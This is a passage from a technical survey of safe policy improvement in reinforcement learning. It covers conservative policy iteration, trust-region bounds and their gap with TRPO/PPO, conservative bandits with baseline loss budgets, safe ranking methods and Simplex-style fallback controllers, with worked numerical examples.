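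If the new policy's expected advantage is zero or more in every state, it can't be worse than the old one, whichever states it visits. For instance, using B on clear coils and A on iced ones raises the return to 5.52. But estimated advantages are rarely right in every state. Kakade and Langford cite a bound for a policy that always picks the action that looks best. If the value estimates are off by up to ε, its return may fall by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and returns on a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 could lower the return by 0.9.

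### Mixing in a little of the candidate

Kakade and Langford's remedy, conservative policy iteration, follows the candidate only a small fraction α of the time:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s)$$

Until the mixture first follows the candidate, it visits the same states the old policy would have visited, so the gain from that first departure is the average advantage measured under the old policy. Unfamiliar states can reduce performance only if the mixture departs at least twice. The gain therefore grows in proportion to α and the possible loss in proportion to α², so a small enough α always improves performance if the average advantage is positive.

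Kakade and Langford multiply all returns by 1 − γ, so that rewards between 0 and R give returns between 0 and R. Let 𝔸 be the candidate's average advantage over the old policy's states, and ε the largest size of its expected advantage in any single state. On that scale, they prove

$$\rho(\pi_{\text{new}})-\rho(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

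Since ε is at most R, replacing the fraction with 2αR/(1 − γ) gives a simpler, slightly weaker bound. This bound is largest at the mixing rate α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R), which guarantees a gain of 𝔸²/(8R).

With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and an average advantage of 0.1, the safe mixing rate is 0.1 × 0.1/4 = 0.0025, so the new policy follows the candidate in one decision out of 400. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee of improvement disappears once the rate reaches 0.005. If the operator switched to the candidate completely, the theorem would only rule out a loss greater than 17 on the same scale.

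The rule is cautious in the coil example. It gives a mixing rate of 0.024 percent, although any rate up to 21 percent improves on the old controller and the best rate is about 10 percent.

These calculations assume known advantages, but conservative policy iteration also has a guarantee with estimated ones. At each update, the algorithm estimates 𝔸 from fresh runs, subtracts an error allowance and uses the result to set how much of the new policy to mix in. It stops when the estimate is too small to prove a gain. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves the policy. For two actions, δ = 0.05 and a target accuracy of 0.1, the proof's inequality requires about 360,000 runs per update and allows for up to 7,200 updates.

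The guarantee also applies to performance from restart states, which can differ from the ordinary starting states. Kakade and Langford assume that the algorithm can restart the system from states spread widely over the problem, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible with a patient or a building. Each update improves the return from the restart states, but they acknowledge that the return from the ordinary starting states need not improve. Restarting only from the ordinary states would remove this gap, but learning could then stall. In their two-state example, ordinary gradient learning goes from visiting one of the states 20 percent of the time to one part in ten million, so the better action available there has almost no effect on the gradient.

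### Larger steps with the same guarantee

Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, keep the mixture but choose α from a tighter bound, and their algorithm stops when no further improvement is provable. A longer version by Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, gives the mixing rate and the guaranteed gain, now for ordinary returns, as

$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{\gamma\,D\,S},\qquad \text{gain}\ \ge\ \frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{2\gamma\,D\,S}$$

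D is how much the candidate's action probabilities differ from the old policy's, summed over actions and averaged over the states the old policy visits. S is the difference between the candidate's highest and lowest expected advantage across states. If the formula gives a rate above 1, the algorithm switches to the candidate completely.

Conservative policy iteration in effect uses the worst possible D and S, while safe policy iteration uses their actual values. The actual values shrink as learning approaches the best policy, so the steps can grow. Metelli and colleagues prove that safe policy iteration reaches the best policy after finitely many updates if the advantages are exact and there is only one best policy. They also compare the algorithms on small test problems, including a simplified game of blackjack.

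Another variant sets a separate mixing rate for each state and keeps the old policy wherever the candidate looks worse. This should suit the coil example, where B helps only on clear coils. But its bound is looser, and the best rate it can justify on days with clear coils is 0.054 percent, although switching to B completely on those days would be safe.

### The trust-region bound

A mixture of two policies is awkward for neural networks, since an update to the network's parameters doesn't produce one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extend the bound to any new policy by replacing α with a distance. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If α is the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any state, and ε is now the largest advantage of any action in absolute value, they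 prove

$$\rho(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

L estimates the new policy's return from the old policy's data. It is the old return plus the new policy's advantages, summed over the states that the old policy visits. The square of total variation is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, so the largest KL divergence across states can replace α².

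An algorithm can therefore maximize L minus the penalty, which is a lower bound on the true return. At the old policy, the penalty is zero and the bound equals the true return. Any policy that raises the bound must raise the true return by at least as much, so each new policy is at least as good as the previous one.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, the penalty constant is 4 × 0.99/0.01² = 39,600. If the largest KL divergence is 0.01, the penalty is 396. At that divergence, at most about 7 percent of the probability can move in each state, which can raise the predicted return by at most about 14. The predicted gain can exceed the penalty only if the divergence is below about 0.000013. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change this threshold, because the gain and the penalty scale together.

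The table compares the rules in the coil example, assuming known advantages. The old controller's return is 5.

| Rule for choosing the mixing rate | Rate | Guaranteed gain in return |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration, simplified bound | 0.024% | 0.0001 |
| Safe policy iteration, one rate per state | 0.054% on clear coils only | 0.0003 |
| Trust-region bound | 0.27% | 0.0013 |
| Safe policy iteration, single rate | 0.90% | 0.0044 |
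| Best single rate, if the environment were known | 10% | 0.048 (actual gain) |

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version with half the constant to train language models, but such refinements are too small to close the gap.

### What the practical algorithms drop

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps". Their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), departs from the theorem in several ways:

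- It maximizes L subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which they set to 0.01 in their robot experiments, instead of subtracting the penalty.
- It limits the average divergence over states, because a separate limit for every state is too hard to estimate and enforce.
- It uses advantages estimated from samples, although the proof assumes exact ones.

With a limit on the average divergence, the policy may still change drastically in rarely visited states, such as those with iced coils. In the experiments this did little harm. TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while an earlier method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forward. A version that limited the maximum divergence was practical only for balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO. The published curves average five runs, so they don't show how often an update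 made an individual policy worse.

A weaker guarantee survives the switch to an average limit. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) bound how much a single TRPO step can lose. Keeping the old policy always satisfies the limit and has a predicted gain of zero, so the chosen policy's predicted gain is at least zero. Only the penalty for visiting different states remains, which gives

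$$\rho(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ \rho(\pi)-\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for an average divergence of at most κ, with ε again the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the possible loss is 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, so the guarantee is empty.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler and widely used successor, stops rewarding a change to an action's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't enforce a limit. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that nothing pulls the policy back once it is outside the range, so the divergence between the old and new policies can grow without limit. For example, an update meant for one state can push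 the ratio further out in another, because both depend on the same network parameters. The paper adds a penalty that applies only outside the trust region.

*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that PPO's clipped objective has a monotonic-improvement guarantee through mirror learning, a general theory of policy updates that discourage large changes. The guarantee assumes exact advantages and that every update finds the best policy for the objective, but in practice PPO takes some gradient steps on a batch of samples. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes the same gap for mainstream methods in general. Their guarantees hold for problems small enough to list every state, or nearly so, but in practice the methods use neural networks, and they can then oscillate or even settle on the worst policy. The paper proposes algorithms intended to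 restore the guarantees for any class of function.

The practical algorithms take steps too large for the theorem to apply, even if nothing else stood in the way. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) cites measurements in which TRPO and PPO kept the average KL divergence around 0.05, at least 20 times too large to guarantee improvement. By the calculation above, it is closer to 4,000 times too large for a discount factor of 0.99. The paper also notes that methods with steps small enough to keep the guarantee make "exceedingly small policy improvements". Monotonic improvement is therefore proved only for idealized versions of TRPO and PPO, and the claim that the versions people run also improve monotonically rests on experience.

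### Small steps with a learned world model

A learned model of the environment adds its own errors. Delgrange and colleagues, whose limit on probability ratios came up earlier, study a policy that improves inside such a model. Their examples include the region to which the model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 and a case in which the network's internal description of states misleads it.

From the start state, the system moves to state 2 with probability 1 − p and to state 3 with probability p. Under the old policy, which almost always picks action 1, both states have nearly the same value, so the network learns to treat them as one. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 in state 2 but −2/p in state 3. If the learner finds the reward of 2 while exploring, it may switch to action 2 in both states. With p = 0.1, it then earns 2 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise, an average of −0.2 before discounting.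 The network would have to tell the two states apart to avoid this, but the old policy's data don't train it to do so.

Limiting each update helps with both examples, since the policy can't jump to the action that looks best. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the true gain is at least the gain predicted by the model minus

$$\zeta=E\left(\frac{L_R}{\gamma}+K\,L_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

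E is the average episode length under the old policy, and D is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability. L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states. K measures how strongly values can vary between neighboring states in the model. An operator can measure the errors because they are averages over what the old policy does, whereas the bounds of Petrik and colleagues need a limit on the error of every state-action pair.

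The theorem requires D to be below 1/γ, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99, an update may raise an action's probability by at most about 1 percent. PPO usually clips the change at 10 or 20 percent. With γ = 0.9, episodes of 100 steps, D = 1.05, perfect predictions of the next state and an average reward error of 0.01, the slack is 32, although discounted rewards of at most 1 per step can't add up to more than 10. The slack is still 22 if the policy doesn't change at all, so smaller policy updates can't make up for an inaccurate model.

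*Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that doesn't have even this kind of guarantee. The method uses a warning signal to decide how far to trust a model's predictions, but the signal isn't a calibrated limit on the model's error. When the method cuts a prediction short, it also takes on any error in the estimated value of the state where it stops.

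Delgrange and colleagues' practical algorithm, DeepSPI, modifies PPO by subtracting the model's prediction errors from the advantages inside the clipped objective, so that clipping also limits changes to the network's representation of states. In a small maze built like the second example, PPO merged the two critical squares and reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them separate and reached about 8.

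In tests on 57 Atari games with extra randomness, including a 30 percent chance that the previous action repeats, DeepSPI had better combined scores than PPO and DeepMDP, which trains the same kind of model but adds the prediction errors outside the clipped objective. DeepSPI also predicted the next state more accurately. These results show that the method learns well, but they don't test the guarantee, because a policy can reach a high final score despite bad updates along the way. The algorithm also only discourages ratios outside the permitted range, and strictly enforcing that range proved much harder.

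A variant called DreamSPI matches the theorem more closely because it improves the policy entirely on imagined runs of the learned model. It made progress on several games, but its median score was lower than the other methods'. The authors attribute the lower score partly to DreamSPI learning only from fresh data, without the store of past experience that most model-based methods use.

### How far to move in one update

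Since the provable steps are so small, some recent work looks for better ways to choose larger ones. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to more uncertain advantage estimates. It assumes that estimation errors are normally distributed around zero with variance σ², and that the true advantages have prior variance τ². The best guess of a true advantage is then the estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). The update raises or lowers each action's probability according to this scaled-down estimate, with a penalty for moving away from the old policy.

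For example, suppose the old policy picks each of two actions half the time, with estimated advantages of 1 and −1. With a penalty weight of 1 and exact estimates, the better action's probability rises to 0.88. If the error variance is three times τ², the estimates shrink to a quarter of their size and the probability rises only to 0.62. This resembles the soft version of the copying rule, in which the probabilities of rare actions can change less than those of common ones.

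Oren and colleagues report better overall performance on 9×9 Go, chess, simulated robots and learning from fixed data. They also prove that repeated updates converge to the best policy in an idealized setting. These results do not guarantee that every update is no worse than the baseline, since a rule that is best on average may still make the policy worse on a particular update. The assumption that errors center on zero is also doubtful in states the data hardly cover, where a neural network can be consistently wrong.

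Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, ask whether a fixed allowance for changing the policy is better used in one step or in several. After each small step, they measure the next change from the policy just reached rather than from the recorded actions. They tested this on nine simulated locomotion tasks with fixed data, where an expert scores about 100. With small allowances, one step and four steps did about equally well, averaging 66.6 and 69.1. With medium allowances, four steps averaged 79.9 and one step averaged 41.9.

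The reason for this difference is uncertain. A control experiment that measured all later changes from the first policy gave about equally good results on average. A longer chain also makes its first step smaller, which changes the value estimates that all the steps use. Some other versions of the method collapsed on expert data when they took more steps.

The proof shows that if the value estimate stays fixed over repeated steps, its error enters the guarantee only twice, once for the first policy and once for the last, no matter how many steps lie between them. However, the estimate is an average over recorded states, so a policy that raises this average can still lead the system into worse states.

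*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) gives a step size at which a single policy update both raises the return and lowers a measure of risk, even when the two goals favor different parameter changes. The step size depends on a bound on how sharply return and risk can curve as the parameters change, and this bound is hard to establish for a large neural network.

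### The baseline moves with the policy

All these guarantees compare a policy with its immediate predecessor. If every update met the exact guarantee, every later policy would be at least as good as the first one deployed. If each update allows a small loss or a chance of failure, these add up over the updates, as they do for repeated safety tests.

The limit on change also applies to each update separately, so small changes can add up. If an update may raise an action's probability by 10 percent of its current value, an action that the original controller took once in 200 decisions can be chosen more than half the time after 49 updates. A guarantee relative to the original controller therefore still needs a separate test against that controller's recorded score. Language-model training often instead uses a penalty that keeps the policy close to a fixed reference model.

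## Learning on the running system under a baseline budget

Another family of methods caps the total reward a learner may lose while it experiments on a live system, which limits on the size of each update don't do. The learner may experiment as long as its total expected reward stays close to what the original baseline would have earned, and it returns to the baseline when it has used up the allowed loss.

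### Saving up for an experiment

The idea is easiest to see in a bandit problem, where one round has no effect on the next and the learner picks one of several actions each time. It observes the reward of the action it took and learns nothing about the others, so somebody has to run an untried action to find out how good it is. As a formula, the revenue constraint of Wu and colleagues requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

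$$\sum_{s\le t}\big[\mu(a_s)-(1-\alpha)\mu_0\big]\ge 0\qquad\text{after each round }t$$

where μ₀ is the baseline's mean reward and μ(a_s) is the mean reward of the action played in round s. The sum on the left is the budget, meaning the expected reward earned so far minus the total that the constraint requires. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following in each round:

1. It computes a confidence interval for the mean reward of every alternative action.
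2. It proposes the action whose interval reaches highest. Such an action is either good or poorly known, so playing it brings reward or information.
3. It adds up a pessimistic total, in which the proposed action and all earlier plays of alternatives count at the lower ends of their intervals.
4. If that total still meets the requirement, it plays the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

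Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1. Each round raises the required total by 0.45, so a baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested action might earn nothing and use up 0.45 of the budget, so the learner has to play the baseline nine times before trying the action once. The worst-case total after those ten rounds is 4.5, which just meets the constraint. The baseline's reward cancels out of the calculation, so the number of baseline rounds needed per experiment is always (1 − α)/α, or 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01.

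The learner has to keep drawing on its budget for some time, because a few good results don't raise the lower end of an interval much. Wu and colleagues' experiments have a baseline with mean 0.5 and four alternatives with means 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. With their simplest interval and δ = 0.0001, the lower end for the best alternative stays at zero for about 140 plays, even if its observed average is exactly 0.6. The debt from this action peaks at about 100 after about 800 plays, and the learner needs about 2,000 baseline rounds to cover it. After the peak, the debt shrinks because step 3 revalues all the earlier plays each time the interval narrows.

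### The price in regret

Regret is the reward a learner gives up by not playing the best action from the start. For n rounds and K alternatives, Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB's regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where L grows only logarithmically with n. An ordinary bandit algorithm pays the first term anyway. The second is the price of the constraint, and it hardly grows however long the system runs. A simpler strategy that saves the whole budget first and then explores without restriction multiplies the first term by about 1/(αμ₀) instead.

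The extra regret from the baseline constraint also depends on the gap between the baseline and the best action, since each round spent on the baseline adds exactly that gap. If the baseline is optimal, the constraint adds no regret. If it is nearly optimal and the alternatives are clearly worse, the learner soon discards them, and the constraint adds little regret even when α is small.

Wu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm meeting the constraint has worst-case regret at least proportional to K/(αμ₀) or √(Kn), whichever is larger. This holds even if the constraint applies only to the last round, so enforcing it in every round increases worst-case regret by at most a logarithmic factor.

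But the constants in the bound are large. With the means above, α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the full version of the theorem bounds regret at about 27,500, while always playing the baseline gives a regret of only 1,000. The bound falls below the baseline's regret after about 380,000 rounds. In simulations averaged over about 4,000 runs per setting, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as unconstrained UCB. Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm that controls the loss only at the end, had low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds.

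The total loss that a fractional constraint allows also grows with the number of rounds. With a baseline reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, it permits a loss of 500 relative to the baseline after 10,000 rounds. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the expected loss relative to the baseline to a logarithmic amount. It relies on a baseline that takes each action some of the time, so running it already provides data on the alternatives. *SHPRR* (2026) treats a harder case, in which the learner has a fixed loss budget but can't play the baseline to rebuild it.

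### When the baseline's own reward is uncertain

If μ₀ is unknown, Wu and colleagues estimate it and use the upper end of its interval in the requirement. Having to estimate μ₀ doesn't change the order of the regret bound, and it made little difference in their simulations. But comparing a low estimate of the new action with a high estimate of the baseline can count the same uncertainty twice, as in the safety tests that reject the baseline itself. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) gives the example of two identical actions. If their common reward lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and α is 0.1, using separate estimates gives 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14, which counts against the budget. The true difference is the reward minus 0.9 times itself, which is at least 0.04.

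Cheng therefore bounds the difference directly, with one confidence set for both rewards, and shows that the resulting limit is never looser. A further version recalculates the bound on all past decisions whenever new data arrive, and keeps the old bound if that was better. In simulations with 20 earlier observations, 200 rounds, α = 0.05 and 256 runs per setting, the share of rounds spent on the baseline was as follows:

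| Method | Earlier data on varied actions | Earlier data on the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| One bound on the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| The same, recalculated with new data | 0.5% | 12.1% |

All three met the constraint in every run, while an unconstrained learner broke it in 16.4 percent of runs when the earlier data covered only the baseline. The simulated rewards were linear in the actions' features, as the proof assumes. The second column is more relevant to an operator who has only the old controller's log, and almost all of the improvement there comes from recalculating.

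### When an experiment changes the state

In a system with states, an experiment can do damage after it ends. Take a variant of the iced-coil example in which the baseline, setting A, succeeds on half of all days with a clear coil. Setting B succeeds on 60 percent of such days but ices the coil for the next five days, during which A always fails. A bandit check covers only the day of the experiment, so it approves B because 0.6 is above the required 0.45. Over all six days, B yields an expected 0.6 successes, but the constraint requires 2.7. The operator therefore needs a margin of 2.1 before trying B, which takes 42 days of running A with a clear coil to accumulate. The budget falls by 0.45 on each of the five iced days, even though the operator is already running the baseline.

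Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how to define the constraint in such problems. No algorithm can guarantee that the learner's rewards will always at least match those the baseline would have received, because even the best policy can have bad luck. If the best action succeeds 60 percent of the time and the baseline 50 percent, independently, then on the first day there is a 20 percent chance that the best action fails where the baseline would have succeeded. A constraint on the rewards received must therefore allow for a shortfall that grows with the square root of time.

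Comparing long-run average rewards removes the effect of luck but ignores the rewards earned before a policy settles into its average, such as those from the five iced days. The expected reward over everything the algorithm might have done would include those days, but nobody can estimate it accurately from the single history that occurred. Garcelon and colleagues therefore take as given the sequence of policies the algorithm actually ran and average only over the environment's randomness. The constraint must hold for that average at every step, with high probability.

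(A guarantee on received rewards is possible if the baseline always pays the same known amount. Nine baseline rounds at exactly 0.5 bring in 4.5, enough to cover a tenth round that earns nothing. Du, Wang and Huang, in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, study constraints on received rewards, and Wu and colleagues use one for rewards that an adversary picks. The price in that case rises from about 1/(αμ₀) to its square.)

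Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, keeps a set of plausible models of the environment and proposes the policy with the highest average reward in any of them. It then evaluates each policy it has used under the model least favorable to that policy, and subtracts an allowance for how much the total reward depends on the starting state. The algorithm also has to predict how long it will run the proposed policy, so it lets each phase last at most one step longer than the previous one. If the pessimistic total is too low to meet the baseline guarantee, it runs the baseline.

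Regret still grows with the square root of the number of steps T, as it does without the constraint. But the number of baseline steps may also grow with √T, whereas in a bandit it hardly grows. If the system restarts after a fixed number of steps, each episode resembles a bandit round, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. The proof for systems without restarts assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, which rules out permanent damage.

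The main experiment uses a warehouse that holds up to six items and faces random demand. The baseline reorders by a fixed rule and earns 0.565 per step, against 0.603 for the best policy. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 always met the constraint, while the unconstrained version broke it a significant share of the time early on, especially for small α. Under the baseline, total reward differs by only 0.651 between the best and worst starting states, little more than one step's reward, so the experiment hardly tests recovery from a bad state. The implementation also re-evaluated old policies with new data, which improves results but invalidates the regret proof. With seven stock levels, seven order sizes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a single term of the proof's upper bound on the number of baseline steps exceeds 30 million.

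### A threshold for every episode

A cumulative budget allows a learner to perform very badly one day if it has performed well for the month before. Li and colleagues prevent this with a per-episode threshold γ, set κ below the baseline's expected reward. Good performance in earlier episodes no longer makes room for a large loss later, so the learner has to keep each experiment small.

In the simple bandit, the learner can keep its expected reward close to the baseline's in every round by randomizing. If the baseline earns 0.5 and an untested action might earn nothing, choosing the untested action with probability 0.1 and the baseline otherwise gives an expected reward of at least 0.45. On average, this tries the untested action as often as playing it once after every nine baseline plays.

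Li and colleagues' StepMix applies this to longer episodes. It calculates a pessimistic value for each policy that follows the baseline for the first h steps and an optimistic policy afterwards. Suppose the threshold is 2.2 and the value is 2.3 with two baseline steps but 2.0 with one. StepMix then follows the baseline in the first step and uses the optimistic policy one third of the time in the second step and always after that. The pessimistic value of this mixture is exactly 2.2.

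A variant, EpsMix, picks one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. It meets the threshold only on average over this random choice, so the chosen policy may fall below the threshold.

In *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove matching upper and lower bounds on the regret under a cumulative constraint for problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The table gives the extra regret from the constraint in each setting, omitting constants and logarithms. Δ₀ is the gap between the baseline and the best policy, and κ is the allowed loss per episode.

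| Setting | Scope of the constraint | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit (Wu and colleagues) | All rounds so far | K/(αμ₀) |
| Episodes (Yang and colleagues) | All episodes so far | H³SA × Δ₀/[κ(κ + Δ₀)] |
| Episodes (Li and colleagues) | Each episode | H³SA × Δ₀(1/κ² + S/κ) |

Li and colleagues describe their extra term as matching the lower bound up to a constant, but its 1/κ² exceeds the lower bound's 1/[κ(κ + Δ₀)] by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/κ. This factor is large when the allowed loss κ is small compared with the baseline's gap Δ₀. With Δ₀ = 0.1, it is 3 for κ = 0.05 and 11 for κ = 0.01. It is unclear whether the stricter constraint requires an extra term that much larger, since the lower bound was proved for the weaker constraint.

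Their tests use random problems with five states, five actions and episodes of three steps. Over ten runs per setting, both methods reached the best policy without breaking the threshold, while an unconstrained algorithm broke it in early episodes. Replacing the known baseline with one learned from 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes made little difference. The theorem for that case requires a number of episodes proportional to H⁵SA/κ̄², where κ̄ is half the distance between the recorded policy's value and the threshold. For these problems with κ̄ = 0.1, that is about 600,000 episodes before including constants and logarithms.

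Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give every episode its own exploration budget and override the exploring policy when necessary to stay within it. Their algorithm also decides when in an episode to explore, because if it always started at the beginning and ran out of budget halfway, it would learn little about later states.

Some recent work applies the limit to every action. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), a group of learners shares one action per round, and that action's expected reward must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same rule. Both papers assume rewards are linear in the action's features. If the actions form a continuous range, as in the first paper, a learner can try an action close to the baseline's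 instead of randomizing.

### Checking the budget without a model

Estimating a model by counting transitions works only in small problems. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) uses importance weights instead. Its algorithm estimates each policy's performance from all episodes recorded so far, subtracts an error allowance from each estimate, and runs the proposed policy only if the sum of the results meets the cumulative constraint.

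The weights compare a policy with the mixture of all policies that produced the data, which keeps them smaller than if they compared it with the baseline alone. If 90 episodes came from the baseline and 10 from a trial policy, no weight exceeds 10 when the algorithm re-evaluates the trial policy, however long the episodes are. The weights for a policy that has never run have no such limit, so the theorem assumes that no policy in the permitted class differs too much from the mixture of policies run before it. Under this assumption, the reward lost by running baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. The method also works with continuous states and actions, though it has to store all its data.

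### Search rankings and recommendations

A website's current strategy usually makes different choices for different visitors. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) therefore lets the baseline's expected reward vary from visitor to visitor, and compares the learner's total reward with the baseline's. It assumes that rewards are linear in known features, so a click on one item also gives information about similar items.

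*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) applies the idea of a trusted baseline to search engines. Its algorithm, SEA, trains a new ranking policy on the clicks that the deployed policy collects. SEA deploys the new policy once the lower confidence bound on its performance, estimated from recorded data, reaches the upper bound for the deployed policy. The new policy then shows rankings that the old one would never have shown, which provides data for the next improvement. In tests on text classification and document retrieval, SEA earned more reward during training than both methods that learn only from the old policy's log and methods that explore freely.

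The theorem guarantees that, at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90 percent at the paper's setting of δ = 0.05. But SEA repeats the check after every interaction, and the theorem doesn't bound the chance of at least one error over the whole run. SEA also tests each policy on the clicks it was trained on, although it relies on bounds from Thomas and colleagues that require the policy to be chosen independently of the test data.

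Other ranking methods stay close to the existing list. *BubbleRank* (2018) starts from the production system's list and improves it using clicks. Its regret is higher if the initial list is worse. *Exploration of Unranked Items in Safe Online Learning to Re-Rank* (Shiino, Abe and colleagues, 2023) also swaps a listed item for an unlisted one, chosen by its upper confidence bound. In experiments, this method had lower long-term regret than the alternatives tested, and no safety violations.

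Clicks depend on a document's position as well as its quality, so some guarantees for rankings require a correct model of how users click. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't require the model to be correct. The method removes the incentive to place a document much higher than the trusted ranking does, and the paper calls it unconditionally safe.

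Users often find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to score one. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies learning from such comparisons. If every item became better by the same amount, no comparison would change, so a pessimistic estimate of total quality can stay far too low however much data the learner collects. Deb and colleagues prove that using a bandit safety check unchanged can then make regret grow in proportion to time. They instead score each item by its probability of beating the best available one, which depends only on differences in quality, and apply the cumulative constraint to the better item of each displayed pair.

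When its budget runs out, the learner can pair the baseline's item with whichever promising item would give it the most information, because only the better of the two counts. Comparing the baseline's item with itself would give a random result and no information. The user always sees at least one acceptable result, but the other may be poor.

In simulations with 50 items, α = 0.05, 10,000 rounds and 50 repetitions, the unconstrained learner's cumulative score averaged as little as 0.839 of the baseline's and stayed below the required 0.95 for about the first 100 rounds. The constrained learner's score never averaged below 0.991 of the baseline's, but its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's. Always choosing the baseline's item led to 3.5 times the constrained learner's regret. In a second set of simulations, with nonlinear preferences, 40 items and α = 0.02, the constrained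 learner again met the constraint on average, with 2.69 times the unconstrained learner's regret.

These results don't test the theorem directly. Deb and colleagues shrank the confidence intervals in the first set to one twentieth of their proven width, and acknowledge that the safety they report is therefore empirical. They also checked for violations in the average over repetitions, which can hide a violation in a single run. The theorem's extra regret doesn't grow with time, but with the experiment's ten features and α = 0.05, it is at least 2.5 million times the largest quality gap between the baseline and the best item, even without constants. The experiment ran for 10,000 rounds.

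## Keeping the old controller as a fallback

A learner with a loss budget returns to the baseline when the budget runs out. Control engineers also keep the baseline ready, but switch to it based on the system's physical state, such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle. Their guarantees depend on a model, meaning equations that give the next state for every state and action. If the model is right, the guarantee holds on every run and needs no confidence parameter, but it can fail on every run if the model is wrong.

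### The Simplex architecture

"The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades" (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes a way to upgrade control software while the system keeps running, and demonstrates it on a plasma process used in making semiconductors. Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) presents the idea in more general terms. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

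In a Simplex system, a decision module switches from the unverified high-performance controller to the verified baseline when necessary. The baseline can be very simple. In one example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the baseline for an aircraft in danger of hitting the ground is a fixed maneuver of rolling and then pulling up.

The decision module has to switch to the baseline before the system breaks a limit, because afterward the baseline may be unable to help. To decide when to switch, it uses the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline provably keeps the system within its limits from then on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose baseline brakes as hard as it can. At speed v with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, or 0.2 meters at 0.8 meters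 per second with a deceleration of 1.6 meters per second squared. A state is recoverable if every obstacle is farther away than this stopping distance plus a safety margin.

### Drawing the region with a Lyapunov function

Few systems have a formula as convenient as the one for braking distance, so engineers usually get the region from a Lyapunov function. This function V of the state is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step under the baseline.

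Take a system with a single number x as its state, the deviation from a target. Left alone, the deviation grows by 20 percent per step, and the controller adds an input u:

$$x_{\text{next}}=1.2x+u$$

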